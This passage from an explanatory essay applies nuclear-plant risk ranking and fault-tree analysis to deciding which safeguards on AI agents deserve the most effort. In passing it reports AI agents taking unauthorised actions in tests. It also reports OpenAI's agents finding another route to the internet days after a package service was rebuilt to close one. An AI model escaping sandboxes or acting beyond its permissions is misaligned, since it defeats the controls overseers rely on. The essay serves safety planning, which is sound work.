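| Improve both safeguards | 0.02 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.1) | 0.00104 |
| Remove the shared dependence | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Do all three | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.00004 |

Improving both safeguards until they never failed separately would still leave a risk of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 from the server's fault. Removing the dependence without improving the safeguards leaves about the same risk, because two safeguards this weak fail at the same moment 5% of the time by chance. Either change alone removes only about half the original risk, while making both brings it down to 0.00004.

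An analyst who left the server out of the tree would calculate 0.00004 after the two improvements, but the real figure was 0.00104, 26 times as high. OpenAI's package service was a shared part like this server, though it accounted only for the open route, since OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover those runs.

The average also doesn't show how the harm would be distributed. In a test of 1,000 runs, the developer can expect about one harmful run if the server works, and about 20, all in the same week, if the server is faulty throughout.

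### How American nuclear plants rank their equipment

Nuclear regulators have used importance measures for decades to decide which equipment needs the most attention. Traditionally, they started from a fixed set of accidents that a reactor had to withstand. Any part needed in one of those accidents was "safety-related", and the reactor's owner had to follow strict rules on its testing, quality and documentation. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the agency used probabilities only in specialised areas until the Three Mile Island accident, when the major investigations recommended using them more widely.

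The document introduced a rule, known as 10 CFR 50.69, that lets plant owners also sort equipment by its calculated significance. A part is significant if losing it could seriously reduce safety margins, raise the risk, or weaken defence in depth, the practice of having several barriers so that safety never depends on one. Combining the old label with the new ranking gives four "risk-informed safety classes":

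| | Significant | Low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: the strict rules still apply | RISC-3: many of the strict rules no longer apply, but the part must still work |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: the owner must monitor the part and check that it performs as the analysis assumes | RISC-4: ordinary industrial practice is enough |

RISC-3 contains parts that got more attention than their significance seems to justify, and RISC-2 contains parts that got less. The sizes of these two classes therefore roughly measure how well the old label directed effort.

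The South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, tried the method before the rule existed. EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2006) gives its results along with early ones from two other plants, Surry and Wolf Creek:

| Plant and equipment | Safety-related parts of low significance | Other parts found significant |
|---|---|---|
| South Texas, overall | 76% | 1% |
| South Texas, reactor coolant | 34% | 14% |
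| South Texas, auxiliary feedwater | 68% | 6% |
| South Texas, residual heat removal | 64% | 20% |
| Surry, charging system (active parts) | 80% | 18% |
| South Texas and Wolf Creek, containment spray | 98–100% | 0% |

So about three quarters of the closely regulated parts at South Texas mattered little. They may have taken up less than three quarters of the effort, because a plant has many small drain and test valves and few large pumps. The figures also come from plant owners, who save money when a part moves to the more lightly regulated class.

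The parts that nobody had labelled safety-related are better evidence of misplaced oversight, since the owner had no financial reason to find them. They were only 1% of their group, but *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, counts 372 of them among roughly 44,000 parts in 29 systems. The operator promised to raise them to safety-related standards as far as possible, and the committee, which advises the NRC, expected this to make the plant safer.

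Using the rule is voluntary. Owners submitted 73 applications, each for one reactor, between 2014 and September 2025, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The NRC approved 67 and was still reviewing the other six. This shows the method is practical, but because it also saves money, its popularity is weak evidence that it improves safety. The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would go further by letting applicants who meet certain conditions match quality assurance to each part's contribution to safety and risk.

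### Ranking parts without probabilities

Most of the South Texas ranking did not come from importance measures. The operator's risk model covered about 1,200 parts per reactor, of which 886 belonged to the 29 systems. Those 886 were 4% of the 22,380 parts the operator ranked for each reactor.

A working group of engineers, operators and other specialists ranked the rest by judgement, using a fixed procedure. NRC's *Meeting on Risk-Categorization Process for Exemption from Special Treatment Requirements* (2000) describes how they first gave each function of a system a score from 0 to 5 on five questions, and then multiplied each score by a weight:

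| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the plant need this function to limit an accident? | 5 |
| Do the emergency procedures call for it? | 5 |
| Would losing it disable another significant system? | 4 |
| Could losing it start an accident? | 3 |
| Does the plant need it to shut down or change operating mode? | 3 |

A function with a total of up to 20 out of 100 was ranked as having no risk significance, up to 40 as low, up to 70 as medium, and above 70 as high. A function that scored 4 on the first question, 2 on the second and 0 on the others would total 4 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 30, which is low. Some answers overrode the total, such as a 5 on emergency procedures, which always meant a high ranking. Each part started with the ranking of the most important function it supported. The group could then adjust that ranking, for instance because the plant had a backup.

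The group also ranked the parts that the risk model covered. Its ranking matched the model's for 83% of them, was higher for 10% and lower for 7%. To be cautious, the operator used the higher ranking when the two differed.

The 83% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the group included a specialist in the risk model and could see the model's data. The operator also told the NRC's advisers that it was comfortable with its cut-offs partly because they matched the group's judgement well. Two methods will agree more often if people choose the cut-offs of one to fit the other.

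### What the NRC's own advisers criticised

The advisers questioned the operator in February 2001. The transcript, NRC's *Joint Subcommittees on Plant Operations and Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001), records several objections that would also apply to AI.

One problem is that two of the measures are relative to the total risk. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, imagined adding a very unreliable system to the plant, one that alone would damage the reactor core about once in 2,000 years. Without that system, the plant's estimated risk of core damage was about 1.2 in 100,000 per year. A part whose loss would have multiplied that risk by 100 would multiply the new total by only about 3.3. The part would look much less important even though the plant had become far more dangerous. A developer with one terrible gap in its oversight could be similarly misled, because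 every other safeguard will look minor until the developer closes that gap. Birnbaum importance avoids this problem because it is the difference between two risks, not their ratio.

The measures also assess each part separately. STP, the plant's operator, ranked a part as low if its Fussell-Vesely importance was under 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was under 2. A hundred parts could each account for 0.4% of the risk, just under the first cut-off, and together account for 40%. To account for this, the operator recalculated the risk with the failure rates of all the low-ranked parts multiplied by ten at the same time, and the increase in risk stayed within the NRC's guidelines.

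This test also partly answers the worry that a part may rank low because it rarely fails, and rarely fail because the strict rules made people look after it. The operator argued that ten times was more than enough, since in its data ordinary parts failed no more often than specially treated ones. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that these data covered only normal operation, and accidents put much more stress on equipment. In 2004 NRC declined to draw a broad conclusion from a similar claim by commenters, because the claim rested on a single study that nobody had submitted for formal review.

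Apostolakis concluded that the cut-offs were reasonable but had no real technical basis, and the operator agreed. He was also unhappy with how the operator calculated risk achievement worth for parts that could fail in several ways or together with others, and said some of the methods were "really wrong". Yet he doubted that correct methods would have changed the ranking much. When the operator tried another calculation, 46 parts changed rank. The working group's judgement had already caught most of those, leaving 12 to reclassify. The committee supported the plant's request in July 2001, but warned that other plants might not be able to copy its approach.

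Shared causes are still hard to include. The current rule, eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, requires owners to consider them and to rank whole systems instead of selected parts. But an industry commenter on the NRC's original proposal said that risk models rarely include causes that affect several systems. In the developer's example, that would mean leaving the shared server out of the tree.

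### Poorly known probabilities

The operator of the South Texas nuclear plant could compare failure rates using records of more than 670,000 components and 166,000 failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents, and each new model may behave differently from the last. The share of runs in which agents took unauthorised actions was nearly 5,000 times as high in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 as in Anthropic's first review, so neither figure would be a safe estimate for a third test.

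Some of this uncertainty doesn't affect the choice between safeguards. In the developer's example, the probability of a harmful attempt multiplies every other term. If it were 0.2 or 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the total would be ten times larger or a hundred times smaller, but network checks would still beat training that removes a fifth of the attempts. A developer can therefore choose the better safeguard without knowing how often its model misbehaves, but it needs to know this to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or whether to run the test at all.

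Other estimates do change the ranking, and a developer can identify them by trying a range of values instead of a single figure. The next table varies the chance that the shared server fails. Removing the dependence now takes as much effort as each of the other improvements, and the live monitor would give the same results as the network checks.

| Chance that the server fails | No change | More training | Network checks | Remove the dependence |
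|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.00095 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.00195 | 0.00156 | 0.00119 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0048 | 0.00384 | 0.00416 | 0.001 |

At a probability of 0.01, network checks are clearly best. At 0.2, removing the dependence is by far the best choice, and even training beats network checks. Removing the dependence becomes the best option at about 0.04, so the developer only needs good evidence of whether the probability is above or below that.

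Trials can provide that evidence. If the server never fails in *n* independent trials, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure probability is below 3/*n*. Concluding that the probability is below 4% would take about 75 trials without a failure. But 75 runs on the same server on the same afternoon are closer to one independent trial than to 75, because a fault present in one run is present in all of them. It would be better to test after each change to the server and under different loads.

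Near misses provide more data than actual harm. In 1,000 runs of the original example, the developer can expect about 20 harmful attempts, only one of which succeeds. If it records all 20, it can check its estimates for each step long before it has seen enough real harm to measure the total. The South Texas working group similarly checked its rankings against records of equipment performance every six months, and once raised a pressure switch from low to medium because the switch had proved unreliable. An AI developer would need to review its estimates at least whenever it changes the model, the scaffold or the permissions.

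### Rare disasters and opponents who adapt

A small probability of a very large loss can dominate the calculation. Suppose a developer fears a data leak that would cost $100,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion and has a one in 10 million chance. The expected losses are $100 and $1,000 a year, so the catastrophe seems to deserve ten times as much attention. But this ranking depends almost entirely on a guess, because nobody can measure a probability of one in 10 million for something that has never happened. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the expected loss from the catastrophe could be anywhere from $10 to $100,000 a year.

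Ranges can expose this problem but can't solve it. It makes more sense to take the worst harms out of the comparison and set a minimum standard for them whatever the calculated risk, such as two safeguards that share no equipment, staff or model. The NRC similarly requires defence in depth alongside the calculations because, it says, engineering analyses contain "unquantified and unquantifiable uncertainty".

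A fault tree also treats probabilities as fixed, but people and capable agents respond to safeguards. Suppose the payroll company faces 100 attempts at invoice fraud a year, all by email, and 10% succeed. A new filter would reduce that to 1%, so the tree predicts one success a year instead of ten. But if the fraudsters switch to the telephone, where 8% of attempts succeed, the company will suffer eight frauds, and the filter will have prevented two instead of the predicted nine. OpenAI's agents also adapted, finding another way to the internet less than two days after OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online.

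Analysts can allow for this by assuming that whoever causes the harm will switch to the easiest route still open, and calculating a safeguard's benefit after that switch. For the payroll company, a rule that covers every change of bank details, however the request arrives, then looks much better than the email filter. The assumption is too pessimistic for honest errors, because a supplier who sends the same invoice twice isn't trying to get around the company's checks.

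### Pathways without a number

Precise figures can draw attention to whatever is easiest to count, which is how some oversight ended up in the wrong place. A developer can measure how often its sandboxes have an open route. It will find it much harder to estimate how likely the people on call are to stop an important test when they should, even though that mattered a great deal at OpenAI on 27 June. If it calculates a probability for the first problem and only describes the second, it will probably fund work on the first. Rounding helps a little, since "about one in 500" sounds less certain than 0.00195. The South Texas practice helps more, because engineers there used fixed questions to score parts that had no calculated probability, and a low calculated figure could never override a higher judgement.

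An AI company could score its control points in much the same way. For each one, it might ask whether a failure could start harm, whether a failure would disable another safeguard, and whether people rely on that control point in an emergency. The person who can stop a test would score highly on the last question even if nobody could estimate how often that person would fail to act.

No scoring method can rank a pathway that nobody has listed. Anthropic's April 2026 threat model had six pathways, and that year's break-ins came through a different one. A company can prepare for unlisted pathways by setting aside part of its oversight budget, outside the ranking, for safeguards that limit damage whatever the cause, such as a cap on an agent's total payments, and for outsiders who look for gaps.

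No formula gives the right size for the reserve, but a company's own history is a reasonable place to start. If three of its last ten incidents and near misses came through pathways missing from its threat model, setting aside 30% would be easier to defend than 5%. The share of incidents from missing pathways should fall as the threat model improves, but a sudden drop to zero might only mean that people had stopped reporting near misses.
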